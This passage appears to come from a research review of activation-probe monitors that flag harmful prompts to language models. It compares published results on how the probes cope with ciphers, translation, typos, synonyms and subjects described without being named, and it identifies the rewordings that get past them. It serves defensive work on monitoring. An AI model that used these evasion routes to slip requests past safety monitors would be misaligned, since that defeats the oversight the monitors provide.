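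The two cipher studies reached different conclusions about training data. Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, and that adding a single family of ciphers helped a lot. Their probe used one token and one layer, while He and colleagues pooled scores over the whole text and all layers, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, the added cipher examples may simply have trained Youstra's probe to flag any enciphered text.

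### Why the results differ so much

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a good score. McKenzie and colleagues describe a mean AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar real-world data as robust generalization. Fomin got 0.912 with Llama and presents it as a failure, because the usual test had given 0.996. Both descriptions are fair, because a probe with that score ranks prompts well enough for a first filter but misses many harmful prompts at a threshold strict enough for blocking.

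Training variety explains much of the rest. Wang and Fomin both used probes on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Wang's probes, trained with one harmful collection, caught 15% to 42% of AdvBench and 8% to 29% of HarmBench. Fomin's probe, trained with 16 collections of all kinds, caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. But some of that improvement came from training data closely related to the test prompts. When Fomin held out both AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on the two together fell from 71% to 45%. Variety helps most when the training data includes prompts similar to those the monitor will have to catch.

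The choice of layer mattered less in these tests. Wang and colleagues trained probes on BeaverTailsEval using the first, middle and last layers of three models. First-layer probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on familiar data but caught only 23% to 33% of AdvBench. Middle-layer probes caught 32% to 46%, which is still poor, so using a deeper layer did not make up for training data that let the probes rely on the wrong cue.

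Fomin compares only layers from about 60% of the model's depth to the last layer. Average accuracy was 72% at the shallowest of these layers and 82% at the last, but most of that gap comes from one large collection of instructions planted in emails, code and tables. Without that collection, the averages are about 82% and 85%, and plain harmful requests were slightly easier to detect at the shallower layer. Youstra and colleagues found that almost any middle layer worked and only layers at the very beginning and end of the model did worse.

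### What shallow and middle-layer probes should catch

How models process text at different depths suggests how well a subject detector should work after each kind of rewording, though several of these predictions are untested.

| Change | Shallow probe | Middle-layer probe | Evidence from probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Catches it if the new word's vector resembles one from training | Usually catches it | No separate test |
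| Typo | Often loses the mistyped word | Also loses it at that token, but may recover it from later words | Tested at the last layer only |
| Translation | Misses much of it, apart from names spelled the same way | Catches most of it | Tested with probes that read all layers |
| Cipher | Misses it | Catches it only if the model can decode it | Tested with all-layer and middle-layer probes |
| Description that never names the subject | Misses it | Catches it if the model has worked out the subject | None |

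The tests on new data sets don't isolate the effect of synonyms, because the prompts' phrasing, length and topic change too. A cleaner test would replace only the name of the subject, such as "anthrax" with "Bacillus anthracis", and compare probes at several depths with a keyword list. An operator could add common synonyms to the training data, though the same synonyms could go into the keyword list.

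Probing a deeper layer may help less with typos than one would expect. David and colleagues found that, from layer 8 of 32 onward in Llama, typos rotated the activation at the mistyped token about as much in deep layers as in shallow ones. The model seems to recover the meaning over the next few words rather than at the typo itself. However, their typos didn't change the number of tokens. A typo that splits a rare name into different tokens could be worse for a shallow probe, which depends on the model having already combined them.

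The strongest result on translation comes from He and colleagues, whose English-trained probes worked almost as well in other languages. But those probes used every layer, so they could rely on the middle layers, where representations are most similar across languages. The result doesn't show whether a probe limited to the first third of the model would also work across languages.

The cipher tests support the prediction for deeper probes, since detection depended on whether the model could decode the text. The prediction for shallow probes has weaker support. Youstra and colleagues found worse results at the very start of the model, but their test could not distinguish recognizing harm from recognizing a cipher.

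For a company that wants to detect one person or one pathogen, the most important gap is that none of these studies tested a monitor on prompts that describe the subject without naming it. For example, a user might ask about "the bacterium in the letters sent to American senators in 2001" and never write "anthrax". The experiments on two-step recall suggest that a middle layer would often encode what the description refers to, but they recovered this by copying activations into another prompt, not with a trained probe. The nearest result for a monitor is from Gemini, where the selected probe missed 42% of attack requests retold as stories, though those stories may still have named their subject.
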